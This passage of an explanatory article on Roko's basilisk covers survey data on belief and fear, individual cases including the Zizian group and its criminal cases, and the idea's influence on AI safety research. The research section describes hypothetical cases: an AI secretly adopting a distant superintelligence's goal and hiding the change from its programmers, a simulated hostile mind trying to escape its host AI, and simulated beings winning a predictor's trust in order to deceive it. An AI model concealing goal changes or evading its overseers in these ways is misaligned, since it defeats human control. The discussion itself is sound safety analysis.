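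People can fear the basilisk without believing in it. Some of the LessWrong readers who emailed RationalWiki for help were obsessed with the idea even though they knew intellectually that it was silly. Another LessWrong user described a milder reaction to the sermon on hell in James Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*. The user had always thought hell extremely unlikely to exist, but the passage made it feel more probable. People can also act without believing. Yudkowsky has said that he did not believe the argument when he deleted Roko's post.

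### The 2016 survey

The only detailed figures come from a survey of LessWrong's current and former users, which ran from 24 March to 1 May 2016. Ingres, a LessWrong user, organised it and published the results in a series of posts, *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016). The "diaspora" was the many people who had moved from LessWrong to related blogs and forums. Of the 3,083 participants, far more regularly read the blog Slate Star Codex than LessWrong itself.

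Ingres gave the basilisk a whole section of the survey, thinking that one or two questions would leave too much room for speculation. About a third of the participants did not answer the section's opening question, probably because many had already given up on a very long survey. Of the 2,077 who answered, 1,521 (73.2 per cent) knew what the thought experiment was, 158 (7.6 per cent) had heard of it without knowing what it was, and 398 (19.2 per cent) had not heard of it. The number of answers varies by question, and each percentage below is a share of the people who answered that question.

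The survey also asked where people had read the argument. Roko's post was the most common answer, with 323 people, followed by RationalWiki with 314. Since Yudkowsky had removed the post within hours, many of the 323 had probably read a copy. Only 71 people named a news article and 61 named xkcd, so relatively few of these respondents had first encountered the argument through the publicity of 2014.

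### How many thought the argument was correct

When asked whether Roko's argument was correct, 75 people (5.1 per cent) said yes and 1,055 (71.8 per cent) said no. The remaining 339 (23.1 per cent) chose the answer in between, that the argument is correct but its conclusions don't apply for other reasons. Someone might choose this if they thought that an AI could in theory have a reason to punish people, but that nobody can predict an AI well enough to give it one. Another person with the same opinion might have answered no, so it would be a mistake to count the 339 as believers.

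Even 5.1 per cent surprised Ingres, who had expected a couple of per cent at most. Some of the 75 may have been joking. A few per cent of survey answers are usually absurd, a problem known as the "lizardman constant" after people who tell pollsters that lizard people run the world. Ingres regretted not including a control question, such as whether Barack Obama is a hippopotamus.

Some evidence suggests that jokers were rarer than that. The survey included a made-up story, "Synthesis", as a trap, and only seven people claimed to have read all of it. One of the seven was among the 75. In LessWrong's 2023 census, only two of 513 people put the probability that Obama was secretly a hippopotamus at about 100 per cent. But people may be more likely to joke when asked about the basilisk than when asked about their reading.

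Misunderstanding explains a few more of the answers. Eight of the 75 had also said they did not know what the basilisk was, which leaves 67 who claimed to know what they were agreeing with.

Believers might also have hidden their views to avoid embarrassment. To check, Ingres looked for people who skipped the first question about the basilisk but answered the one on depression right after that section, and found eight. If all eight were secret believers, the share of believers would rise only to 5.6 per cent. This check would miss anyone who lied or abandoned the survey at that point. Ingres doubted that many had, having met quite a few LessWrong users and none who seemed likely to call the argument correct.

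The survey then asked whether "Basilisk-like thought experiments" were dangerous.

| Answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not dangerous | 809 | 53.4% |
| Dangerous because they make everybody involved look foolish | 253 | 16.7% |
| Dangerous for social reasons, such as use by a cult | 194 | 12.8% |
| Dangerous for both decision theory and social reasons | 136 | 9.0% |
| Dangerous for decision theory reasons | 63 | 4.2% |
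| Dangerous for other reasons | 54 | 3.6% |

A total of 199 people saw a danger that came from decision theory, more than twice as many as the 75 who had called Roko's argument correct. Only 36 people were in both groups. The other 163 who saw a danger may, like Yudkowsky, have been wary of some variant of the argument rather than Roko's own. The other 39 who had called the argument correct saw no such danger, which is strange if they thought a future AI would torture people for having understood it. This is another reason to doubt that all 75 meant what they said.

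### How many worried, and for how long

Fear was more common than belief. In the survey, 142 people (8.8 per cent) said they had at some point felt some sort of anxiety about the basilisk. Another 189 (11.8 per cent) said they had, but only because they worried about everything. The two groups made up 20.6 per cent of those who answered, though even a moment's unease counted.

| Longest time spent worrying | Share of the 804 who had worried | People | Share of all 1,518 answers |
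|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 714 | 47.0% |
| A few seconds | 29.5% | 237 | 15.6% |
| A minute | 37.1% | 298 | 19.6% |
| An hour | 21.9% | 176 | 11.6% |
| A day | 5.0% | 40 | 2.6% |
| Two days | 2.0% | 16 | 1.1% |
| Three days | 1.5% | 12 | 0.8% |
| A week | 1.5% | 12 | 0.8% |
| A month | 0.6% | 5 | 0.3% |
| One to three months | 0.2% | 2 | 0.1% |
| Three to nine months | 0.0% | 0 | 0.0% |
| Nine months to a year | 0.1% | 1 | 0.1% |
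| Over a year | 0.1% | 1 | 0.1% |
| Years | 0.5% | 4 | 0.3% |

Of the 804 respondents who had worried, 711 (88.4 per cent) stopped within an hour. The other 93 worried for longer, 25 of them for a week or more and five for over a year. Ingres wrote that 93.8 per cent of those who had worried did so for no more than an hour, but that percentage was calculated from everyone who answered, including the 714 who had not worried at all.

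The answers to the two questions are not fully consistent. 
Of the people surveyed, 804 said how long they had worried, but only 331 said they had ever felt anxious, so at least 473 reported worry without anxiety. Many of them may have counted time spent thinking about the puzzle as worry, since 535 people said their longest worry lasted a minute or less. If so, 20.6 per cent is a better estimate of the share who had felt afraid than the 53 per cent implied by the table.

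Most of the fear had passed by the time of the survey. 29 people (1.8 per cent) said they were still worried, and 60 more (3.7 per cent) said they were worried, but only because they worried about everything. Ingres suspected that the survey had unsettled some of them by repeating the words "basilisk" and "worry" so often.

Ingres also tested the remark, which Auerbach had repeated in Slate, that believing in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism". Autistic respondents were somewhat more likely than others to have felt anxious about it. The link was much stronger for people with anxiety disorders, especially obsessive-compulsive disorder. More than half of the 331 respondents who had felt anxious about the basilisk put this down to worrying about everything. Responses to the argument seem to have depended a good deal on how prone people were to worry in general.

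The survey does not reliably show how often the basilisk caused severe distress, because everyone who took part had volunteered. People whom the idea had badly frightened may have left the community or avoided a questionnaire that mentioned it. But people who found the subject fascinating may have been especially willing to answer, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

### Donations to MIRI

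Some critics suspected that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) profited from the basilisk, intentionally or not. Ingres thought the accusation serious and plausible enough to check against what respondents said they had given to charity in the past year.

People who called Roko's argument correct were about twice as likely to have given to MIRI as those who called it wrong. Those who chose the answer in between were no more likely to have given than those who called it wrong. People who had ever worried about the basilisk were also about twice as likely to have donated as those who had not.

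These comparisons rest on very few people. Only 100 respondents reported an amount given to MIRI, for a total of $141,792.50. If all 100 also answered the question about Roko's argument, doubling the usual rate would mean about ten donors among the 75 believers instead of five. The believers gave $6,601, about 5 per cent of the total, and made up about 5 per cent of respondents, so as a group they gave no more than expected for their numbers. Ingres warned that one person lying about a large donation could have changed the result.

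The donations were also too small to suggest that believers were trying to protect themselves. Roko's AI would have expected all their disposable income, but the 75 believers gave MIRI an average of $88 each, in a survey where the median income was $40,000. The most common donation among people who had worried about the basilisk was $10, and Ingres remarked that anyone who took the threat seriously could hardly expect that amount to save them from torture.

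A more likely explanation for the higher rate of giving is that people who worry about the basilisk tend to worry about AI in general, which would lead them to support MIRI whether or not they had heard of Roko. Ingres favoured this explanation but could not test it, because people who reported being worried about AI might have meant the basilisk or AI in general. The giving may also have come before the worry. Roko's threat was aimed at people who already cared about existential risk, so a MIRI donor had more reason to feel threatened than someone who had never given.

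The survey can't show whether fear caused any donations, because its basilisk section didn't include a question about whether people would have given anyway. The survey did include such a question about effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to do as much good as they can with their money and time. In that case, 666 people (39.3 per cent) said the movement had caused them to make donations they otherwise wouldn't have made.

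Other answers about effective altruism give some reason to doubt that anxiety makes people generous. About 40 per cent of respondents had felt moral anxiety over the movement, roughly twice the share who had felt anxious about the basilisk. Effective altruists gave an average of $1,842 to charity if they had felt this anxiety and $1,838 if they had not. People outside the movement gave an average of $258 if they had felt it and $480 if they had not. Guilt about charity differs from fear of torture, but neither seems to have led to large donations in this group.

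People who believed the argument gave MIRI $6,601 that year, so fear could account for at most that much of the money it received from them. Some people who worried about the basilisk but did not call the argument correct might also have given out of fear. Ingres suspected that ridicule over the basilisk had cost MIRI more than it gained, but had no figures for lost donations.

### Later surveys and surveys of AI researchers

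No later survey appears to have repeated these questions, although LessWrong's users have continued to hold censuses, including one with 558 responses in 2023. To shorten the questionnaire, the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) dropped even the previous year's questions about how people use language models. The figures for belief and fear are therefore a decade old. They predate both the publicity about Musk and Grimes and the release of ChatGPT, which brought many more people into contact with AI.

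They also provide very little evidence about the people who build AI. Only 79 respondents to the 2016 survey, or 3.5 per cent of those who named a profession, worked or studied in AI. If belief was as common among them as among the other respondents, about four would have called Roko's argument correct. By 2023 the share in AI had risen to 15.6 per cent, so the earlier results might no longer hold even within the same community.

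Much larger surveys of AI researchers exist, but they cover different questions. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, all of whom had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, 38 to 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Respondents also rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, including false information, mass manipulation and a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. None of the scenarios involved an AI that punishes people for failing to help it. The research group AI Impacts ran versions of this survey four times between 2016 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*.

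A team at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI, so a researcher could have brought up the basilisk unprompted. Karanam reports the results in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The most common answers were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9 per cent) and misinformation (8.8 per cent). Existential risk came up in 3.4 per cent of the answers, and keeping AI under control or aligned with human values in 4.0 per cent. None of the categories Karanam lists is about an AI punishing people who did not help it. But people were naming their greatest worry, and the team sorted the answers into broad groups by hand, so a few mentions of the basilisk could easily have been counted under a larger category.

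The answers also depended heavily on the question. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Similarly, a researcher who had once lost sleep over the basilisk would have had no particular reason to mention it in either survey.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes closest to testing whether AI experts know the ideas behind Roko's argument. Field asked 111 experts how familiar they were with various concepts. Coherent extrapolated volition, the proposed goal that Roko was criticising, was the least familiar of the AI safety concepts on the list. 77 per cent of the experts had never heard of it or had only heard the term, and 8 per cent knew it well or fairly well. Most of the sample were academics, about one in six worked in industry, and only a tenth of the people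 Field contacted had replied. Few of these experts could have followed Roko's original post without help, but they might still have known the basilisk from a webcomic or a news story. None of the three research teams reported why the researchers had chosen to work on AI, so we can't tell whether a threat played any part in their choice.

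## People whose lives it changed

Survey answers can show how common fear of the basilisk was, but not how it affected particular people. The evidence for those effects comes from a handful of individual cases, some much better documented than others.

### Nightmares at the Singularity Institute

The earliest case is an unnamed person at SIAI whose nightmares Roko mentioned in a footnote to his post. He included the footnote because he expected readers to doubt that anyone could take the idea seriously enough to be motivated by it.

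Roko's footnote is second-hand evidence, offered to support an argument. If it is accurate, the person had come across the idea before Roko published it, so the post did not cause the nightmares. Roko did not say what the person's job was, or whether they gave more money or worked differently afterwards. The footnote is fair evidence that the idea frightened somebody close to an AI project, but not that it changed the project.

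Later reports of lasting distress, such as those in the 2016 survey and in readers' emails to RationalWiki, are also mostly anonymous. None is strong evidence by itself, but RationalWiki's correspondents described a kind of fear that psychologists would recognise, one that reasoning does not remove.

### How a fear can outlast the belief

Most people have unwelcome thoughts and forget them. A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder treats such a thought as important and tries to get rid of it, for example by arguing with it or asking others for reassurance. These rituals bring relief for a while, but the person also comes to believe that the thought was dangerous and that the ritual kept them safe. When the thought returns, they feel they have to repeat the ritual.

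Trying not to think about something can make people think about it more. In a well-known 1987 experiment, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues asked students to say whatever came to mind for five minutes without thinking of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they failed. They failed repeatedly. When Wegner's team then told them to think of the bear, they did so more often than students who had never tried to suppress the thought.

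The basilisk suits this pattern unusually well. According to the argument, only people who have thought about the AI are in danger, so thinking about it feels risky. Yudkowsky's instruction not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail you was sensible if the danger was real, but it was very bad advice for an anxious reader. Good counterarguments may not reassure such a reader for long. They can show that the argument is very probably wrong, but someone who wants certainty can always worry about the small remaining probability or a version that nobody has refuted.

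Therapists usually treat obsessions by having people face the frightening thought without performing the ritual, until it no longer frightens them. A person can recover this way without learning anything new about decision theory.

### A breakdown at MIRI

Jessica Taylor's case is much better documented, because she described it under her own name. Taylor was a researcher at MIRI, and in 2021 she published *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* on LessWrong. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a related organisation that runs workshops on reasoning.) She wrote that she had a psychotic episode in 2017 and was hospitalised. During the episode she believed she was evil and had done enormous harm to the world.

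Taylor connected this to her work. Her job required her to take hypothetical scenarios seriously, including one in which somebody's actions led a future AI to torture astronomical numbers of people. She and her colleagues thought this was unlikely but bad enough to matter to their decisions. She regarded her delusion of having created hell as a natural extension of that reasoning. She also described a secretive workplace where people worried that saying too much about AI might help cause a disaster.

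Taylor feared causing torture, whereas Roko's readers feared suffering it as a punishment, so she was not describing an acausal threat. But her account shows how reasoning about tiny probabilities of extreme suffering can become part of a breakdown in someone whose job is to think about AI. It is weaker evidence about what caused the breakdown, because Taylor was looking back after four years and people who knew her disagreed about the cause. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, for instance, attributed it more to her friends outside MIRI than to the institute.

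### LaSota's own basilisk

The best-known case is that of Ziz LaSota, a blogger whose associates are known as the Zizians. Journalists often introduce the group through the basilisk. Longreads, for example, opened its recommendation of a long Wired article about the group with the phrases "Timeless decision theory" and "Roko's basilisk". The name "Zizians" comes from outsiders. LaSota's lawyers say she avoids it and denies that she and her friends have formed a cult.

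LaSota came to the San Francisco Bay Area in January 2016. A publicly editable LessWrong profile, most of which an AI wrote, summarises her blog posts from this period. She hoped to work in technology and donate part of her earnings to help reduce existential risk. She lost her first job after four days and ended up living on boats. She and a friend, Gwen Danielson, started Rationalist Fleet, a project meant to provide cheap floating homes for people in the community.

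LaSota wrote on her blog that she had come to believe that if she kept trying to save the world, a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her until the end of the universe. She believed they would do this because the prospect would demoralise her. She thought her deliberate reasoning could handle such a threat but her intuitions could not, and that the fear would make her less effective.

This reverses Roko's scenario, because the AIs LaSota described would punish her for doing too much to bring about a good future rather than too little. Her own account is good evidence that she was afraid, since it describes a specific version of the threat. But it does not suggest that she gave in, because she did not abandon her efforts to influence the future of AI, as complying would have required.

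*The Zizians* gives the fullest account of what she did instead. It is an undated warning by Mojave, a pseudonymous writer who wanted to stop people from joining her. It describes a 2019 protest but none of the later killings, so it seems to have been written before them. That makes it more useful than descriptions of the group's beliefs by people who already knew about the deaths, but it is openly hostile and relies partly on unnamed informants.

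Mojave quotes LaSota as saying she spent a long time "suffering from Basilisks", and suggests she resolved her anxiety by trying to become one. According to Mojave, she wanted "Nuremberg Trials" for people who had eaten meat, to be held after superintelligent AI arrived. She also sought out AI risk researchers and offered them psychological techniques that were supposed to help them build an AI with total control of the world. A pamphlet her group took to the 2019 protest contains the line "Good will destroy hell and punish all those who would build it".

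Mojave's interpretation is that she was trying to become a basilisk. The pamphlet resembles Roko's scenario in that a good power punishes people for what they did before it existed. But its writers planned to hand the pamphlet to the people it concerned, which makes it an ordinary threat. The punishment also sounds more like retribution than a way to speed up the AI's creation.

### From refusing blackmail to never surrendering

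The group's connection to decision theory does not depend on the basilisk. Mojave traces its conduct to FDT. In Mojave's account, LaSota and her friends extended the theory's case for refusing blackmail into a rule that it is never right to surrender. The reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. People who predictably give in to threats attract more of them.
2. Anyone who tries to make you yield is making such a threat, including a landlord or a police officer.
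3. To deter these people, you must fight so bitterly that coercing you isn't worth the cost.
4. Since the policy works only if you never make exceptions, you must fight even when you are certain to lose.

The first step is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares argued, if the people making threats can predict their targets. The rule departs from their theory at the second step. Unlike a blackmailer, a landlord who wants his land back or an officer called to a disturbance has reasons to act whatever the other person is disposed to do, so an eviction notice is usually what Schelling called a warning rather than a threat.

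Suppose that going to prison or being shot is 100 times as bad as moving out. By FDT's condition for refusing blackmail, resisting is then worthwhile only if fewer than one in a hundred landlords and police officers would still try to evict someone who was certain to resist. Most would, so a follower of FDT would move out.

The third step goes from refusing a threat to fighting it. Someone who promises a ruinous fight, rather than just declining to pay a blackmailer, is making a threat of their own. FDT does not rule this out in every case, since a threat of retaliation might sometimes deter an attacker with little loss to the person making it. But such threats risk the kind of conflict that Kokotajlo described, in which two sides both resolve to punish aggression and disagree about who the aggressor is. In February 2019, according to the LessWrong profile, LaSota wrote that there would be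 "no moral obligation not to perform self defense" if vampires had seized the state. A person who sees the state as an attacker can come to see almost any act of law enforcement as a threat to resist.

The fourth step has a basis in the published theory. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend refusing a blackmailer even after the letter arrives, and even when refusing means ruin. But their recommendation depends on such cases being extremely rare. Somebody who resists repeatedly and is arrested each time has learned that resistance does not deter the police, and should account for that at the next encounter. Mojave makes this point more simply, saying that the group ignored how much stronger its opponents were.

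On 15 November 2019, LaSota and three others held a protest in black robes and Guy Fawkes masks, using vehicles to block the entrance and exit of a site in Sonoma County where CFAR was holding an alumni reunion. Somebody reported that one of them might have a gun, and the authorities sent a SWAT team and a helicopter but found no gun. Witnesses told Mojave that the protesters screamed at the police surrounding them. Mojave thinks the rule against surrender probably played a part in this, but admits that this is speculation.

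Some of their later conduct also fits the rule. Pennsylvania police testified that when they arrested LaSota in a hotel room in January 2023, she lay on the floor with her eyes closed and had to be carried out. The Independent described Alexander Leatham, another of the 2019 protesters, shouting in a California court as officers tried to bring her before the judge. But Leatham gave a different reason for her behaviour, accusing the court of interfering with her hormone treatment.

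Other evidence suggests that members sometimes yielded. Daniel Blank, who was in the hotel room with LaSota, did as the police told him. When a Maryland landowner complained about the group's trucks in February 2025, LaSota told a state trooper that she and her companions were willing to leave, according to the trooper's testimony. They refused only to identify themselves. Since their arrests, members have hired lawyers, filed motions and asked for bail, as most defendants do.

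### The deaths and the criminal cases

Six people have died in events linked to the group. The first was Emma Borhanian, one of the 2019 protesters, who was living in a truck on Curtis Lind's property in Vallejo, California. Lind wanted to evict her and her friends because they had stopped paying rent. According to testimony summarised in SFist's *Sole surviving witness in first Zizian murder case is infirm* (2025), the group was angry about the eviction and threw rocks at Lind's trailer at about one in the morning on 13 November 2022. About six hours later, Suri Dao allegedly lured him outside, where Dao, Leatham and Borhanian attacked him. Lind lost the sight in one eye, but he shot Leatham and killed Borhanian.

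On New Year's Eve that year, Richard and Rita Zajko were shot in their Pennsylvania home. Their estranged daughter Michelle belonged to the group. Lind was stabbed to death on 17 January 2025, before he could testify at the trial of Dao and Leatham. Three days later, a shootout during a traffic stop in Vermont killed David Maland, a US Border Patrol agent, and Felix Bauckholt, a member of the group.

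When prosecutors have suggested a motive, it has been an ordinary one. Open Vallejo's *Man accused of killing witness in Vallejo could face death penalty* (2025) reports that prosecutors allege Maximilian Snyder killed Lind to stop him from testifying. In the Zajko case, the district attorney told reporters there was no "smoking gun" and it was difficult to say what the tipping point had been, according to VTDigger's *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (2026).

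The reasons for the Vermont traffic stop are disputed. *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (Elder-Connors, 2026) reports that, according to Teresa Youngblut's lawyers, agents were trying to detain Youngblut and Bauckholt for "alien smuggling" even though the agents knew that Bauckholt, a German, had a valid visa.

The table gives the latest reported position of the seven people in custody.

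| Defendant | Main charges | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| **Ziz LaSota** | Federal charge of possessing a gun as a fugitive; Maryland trespassing, gun and drug charges | Will represent herself in the federal case (November 2026) |
| **Michelle Zajko** | Murder of her parents; false statements when buying guns; Maryland trespassing, gun and drug charges | Charged with the murders in June 2026; denies involvement |
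| **Daniel Blank** | Maryland trespassing, gun and drug charges | Awaiting trial (June 2026) |
| **Teresa Youngblut** | Murder of David Maland | Pleaded not guilty; first hearing in more than a year held in September 2026; could face the death penalty |
| **Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham** | Attempted murder of Curtis Lind; killing of Emma Borhanian, whom Lind shot | Trial repeatedly postponed; Dao's case suspended for competency hearings (early 2026) |
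| **Maximilian Snyder** | Murder of Curtis Lind | Awaiting trial (early 2026) |

The entries for the California defendants come from WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026). The news about Youngblut's hearing comes from Keays's *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (2026), and the news about LaSota comes from Fenton's *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (2026).

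None of these reports mentions a conviction for any of the deaths, so the accounts of what happened remain largely allegations. Courthouse News noted in 2025 that prosecutors had not charged LaSota with any of the killings. The Associated Press listed no such charge against her in a June 2026 report carried by the San Mateo Daily Journal. In an open letter from jail, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Zajko wrote that she and her friends "aren't a murder cult". She has suggested in court filings that her father killed her mother and then himself.

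### Other explanations

Money and fear of the law could explain much of the violence without decision theory. Tenants sometimes attack landlords who are evicting them, and defendants' friends sometimes attack witnesses. A belief that one must never yield might make such acts more likely, but no attacker has given it as the reason in a published statement.

Isolation may have mattered more than any particular belief. Members lived on boats and later in box trucks, often far from anyone who might have challenged their ideas. Mojave says LaSota urged recruits to get away from their families, friends and partners, and quotes a blogger who accused her of trying to break up a happy marriage. Hours before the killings, Zajko's mother texted her to apologize for their rift, but Zajko, who had not spoken to her parents for about a year, did not reply.

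Mojave also describes sessions in which LaSota kept exhausted people half awake and told them that the two halves of their brains were separate persons. LaSota considered both of her own halves good, but told nearly all her recruits that only one of theirs was, which placed her above them morally. One participant, Maia Pasek, was reportedly going without proper sleep and later died by suicide. Mojave blames LaSota in part, citing an unnamed person "familiar with the matter". That is too little evidence to establish the cause of death, but severe lack of sleep can produce confusion and paranoia even without exposure to ideas such as Newcomb's problem.

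Mental illness is another possibility. In March 2026 LaSota's lawyer told a federal court that she might be incompetent to stand trial. According to CP24's *Leader of cultlike group linked to 6 deaths to be assessed* (2026), he said that she equated being a fugitive with being transgender and had accused a judge of belonging to an organised crime ring. The court ordered an evaluation. But competency concerns whether a defendant can follow the proceedings now, so it is little evidence of anyone's state of mind in 2019 or 2022.

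The group may also have attracted people who were already in difficulty. Mojave thought that LaSota sought out transgender people, many of whom had lost their families' support and had nowhere secure to live. Someone sleeping on the street might have wanted a place on a boat whatever its owner believed. If so, members' desperation when they joined could partly explain both their beliefs and their later troubles.

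Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community, compared the Zizians with several other troubled groups in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025). Brennan found similar problems in groups with quite different doctrines. Their members depended on one another for work, housing and friendship, and spent long hours analysing each other's minds. This suggests that decision theory was not essential to the problems. But Brennan also thought the community's own ideas had contributed, because the community encourages people to believe that the fate of the world may depend on them and to act on arguments that others would find interesting and then ignore. On this view, the rule against surrender was dangerous because it reached people who took it literally and had nobody around to object.

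LaSota and her friends are a poor guide to the motives of people who build AI. The Associated Press describes the group's members as highly intelligent computer scientists, but none of the charges concerns AI research, and LaSota originally planned to use her salary to fund work on existential risk. By 2019 she was protesting against CFAR and accusing it and MIRI of crimes. Apart from the anonymous person with nightmares, Taylor is the only one of these people known to have worked at an organisation trying to design safe AI, and she feared that she might cause the suffering herself.

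## Effects on safety research and the design of AI systems

Acausal threats can influence researchers who aren't afraid of them, by changing which problems they work on or how they want to build AI. Roko's post cannot have started the related work on decision theory, because Dai had published UDT eleven months earlier and Yudkowsky was already working on TDT. But threats that rely on prediction have given researchers test cases for decision theories and have led to a few proposals about what an AI should and shouldn't think about.

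### MIRI's search for a better decision theory

MIRI studied decision theory because it expected advanced AI to meet situations that nobody had tested. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, by Soares and Fallenstein, illustrates the problem with a 2002 experiment in which researchers used a program to evolve an oscillator circuit. In a simulation, the program would have produced an oscillator. On real hardware, it produced a circuit that used the circuit board's tracks as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A superintelligent AI might find equally unexpected solutions with far worse results, so Soares and Fallenstein wanted to understand why a way of making decisions would work before anyone relied on it.

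Some AI safety researchers thought their work required an exact definition of the best available decision, even if no computer could calculate it. The obvious definition is the act that would lead to the best result. But a deterministic program takes only one of its possible acts, which makes the others hard to evaluate. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of each outcome given the act, which is undefined if the act has probability zero. Adding some randomness doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an AI is almost certain to choose badly, and would choose well only if cosmic rays disturbed its hardware. Choosing well would then be evidence of damage, so EDT might rank the better act below the worse one.

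In the blackmail problems, such faults would let anyone who had the AI's code and knew how it made decisions take $100 million from it. Soares and Fallenstein also described a case without a blackmailer, in which an AI plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own programmers. Each side gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. If the programmers' choice matches the AI's 90 per cent of the time, the AI gets an average of 0.9 × 2, or 1.8, by cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3, or 1.2, by defecting. Causal decision theory (CDT) still recommends defecting.

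In MIRI's blackmail problems, a blackmailer sends a message to an AI. In the basilisk, the AI is the blackmailer, its victims are people, and it sends no message, so this research was not an attempt to protect people from the basilisk.

The programme led to FDT and to a 2018 series of essays by Demski and Scott Garrabrant, which treated decision theory as one of four connected problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about. It did not produce a general account of logical counterfactuals. Meanwhile, AI companies built their most capable systems by training large neural networks, without first writing down a decision procedure that anyone could check against an ideal. Soares and Fallenstein had considered that people might need reliable decision-making in AI before the theory was ready. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritise policy and public communication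 over technical research, and the team working on these foundations left later that year.

### Threats between future AI systems

The Center on Long-Term Risk works more directly on threats, to prevent catastrophic conflicts between powerful AIs. Its 2026 agenda concentrates on safe Pareto improvements. The center expects advanced AIs to use these by default, but it considers the work worthwhile because the stakes are high and because an AI that is good at most tasks may not reason carefully about unfamiliar kinds of bargaining. An early mistake could also be permanent, because an AI will not necessarily correct its own views on decision theory. The AI in the retro blackmail problem, for example, sees no reason to make the repair that would save it.

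The researchers plan to test current models for clear mistakes, such as endorsing a commitment that would rule out a safe Pareto improvement later. They expect to find them in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and they are unsure how much they will learn about future systems. They would share the results with safety teams at AI companies, but they worry that a crude remedy could make AIs put off commitments that would have helped. They also plan to write a short case for technical staff at those companies. One of their simplest suggestions is to include good explanations of safe Pareto improvements in training data.

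The group also wants AI to do some of the research. It has found that current models mostly reason poorly about the subject, even with plenty of context, and is developing a benchmark to learn which tasks it can delegate to them. It will keep the benchmark private by default, because companies that trained on it might improve their models' general reasoning.

Most of this work concerns AIs that can communicate and check each other's commitments, so the threats are not acausal, although some of the same theory applies. The work is also a plan to influence AI companies and provides no evidence that anyone has done so.

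### AIs that think about distant superintelligences

To guard against acausal threats, Yudkowsky argued that the builders of the first advanced AI should try to keep it from ever thinking in detail about alien civilisations that might contain superintelligences. For example, if the AI modelled a distant agent that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, it might conclude that the agent would do something terrible unless the AI adopted the same goal and hid the change from its programmers. The AI would then be blackmailed through its own reasoning about the agent, much as Roko's readers were supposed to be.

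Yudkowsky saw other dangers in the same line of thought. A detailed enough model of a hostile superintelligence might itself be a hostile superintelligence, running inside the AI and trying to escape. The AI might come to believe that it was probably living in a simulation, and act on what it thought the simulators wanted. It might also create conscious beings by imagining them, and make them suffer. Since no urgent task requires an AI to study distant minds, he thought the simplest precaution was to keep the AI from studying them.

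Keeping an AI from thinking about alien minds that might threaten it would be harder than it sounds. An AI that wants an accurate picture of the world has reason to ask why humans have seen no aliens, and its builders would have to stop it from pursuing this ordinary scientific question. They might get some of the same protection from the AI's decision theory. An AI that follows causal decision theory ignores a threatener who will never find out what it does, even if it imagines the threat vividly. Yudkowsky noted that the danger depends on the AI being able to model such a mind or to consider theories like functional decision theory.

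The AI researcher Paul Christiano was unimpressed by the idea of a simulated superintelligence breaking out. He also thought safety researchers should demand stronger evidence for worries that sound crazy, because raising weak ones would make people less willing to listen to the others. Yudkowsky replied that he was thinking of a powerful AI designed with goals that kept it from using most of its abilities, and that a smaller, unrestrained mind inside it could be dangerous. He agreed that this was not a concern to lead with when talking to sceptics.

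Christiano has described a related problem that involves no threat. It arises in Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that uses every computer program that could have produced the data so far. A program that is *n* bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. Some short programs simulate universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in them. If those beings worked out that somebody elsewhere was using this method to make important decisions, they could supply accurate predictions until the predictor relied on them and then supply false ones. If specifying their output took 20 fewer bits than specifying the true explanation of the data, their program would have 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much weight.

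Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, because it would take unlimited computing power, and it is unclear whether practical machine learning has a similar weakness. A rule against giving in to threats would not stop the beings in Christiano's example, because they gain control by being trusted, whereas an acausal threatener has to be feared.

No developer has announced that a deployed system follows Yudkowsky's rule. Public chatbots readily discuss aliens, the possibility that we live in a simulation, and the basilisk.

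### What language models say about Newcomb's problem

Researchers have also begun to measure language models' opinions about decision theory. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. Some questions test skill, such as what causal decision theory (CDT) would recommend in a given case, and others test attitudes by asking what the agent should do when the theories disagree. The more skilled models tended to agree more with evidential decision theory (EDT). According to *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, models that scored better on tests of general ability were also more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem. By June 2025 a LessWrong user had tried the problem on the models then available, and all of them took one box.

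The dataset is now a benchmark called DTBench, created by a team at the safety organisation Redwood Research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that DTBench has 407 skill questions and 130 attitude questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. Random guessing would get 40 per cent of the skill questions right.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model, reports the same pattern. Both skill and agreement with EDT rose when the models spent more computation on each question. But EDT and FDT give the same answer to most of the attitude questions, so apparent agreement with EDT could be agreement with FDT. To find out, Anthropic looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 had explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90, it concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always gave their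 answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT instead, and it chose FDT's answer ten times.

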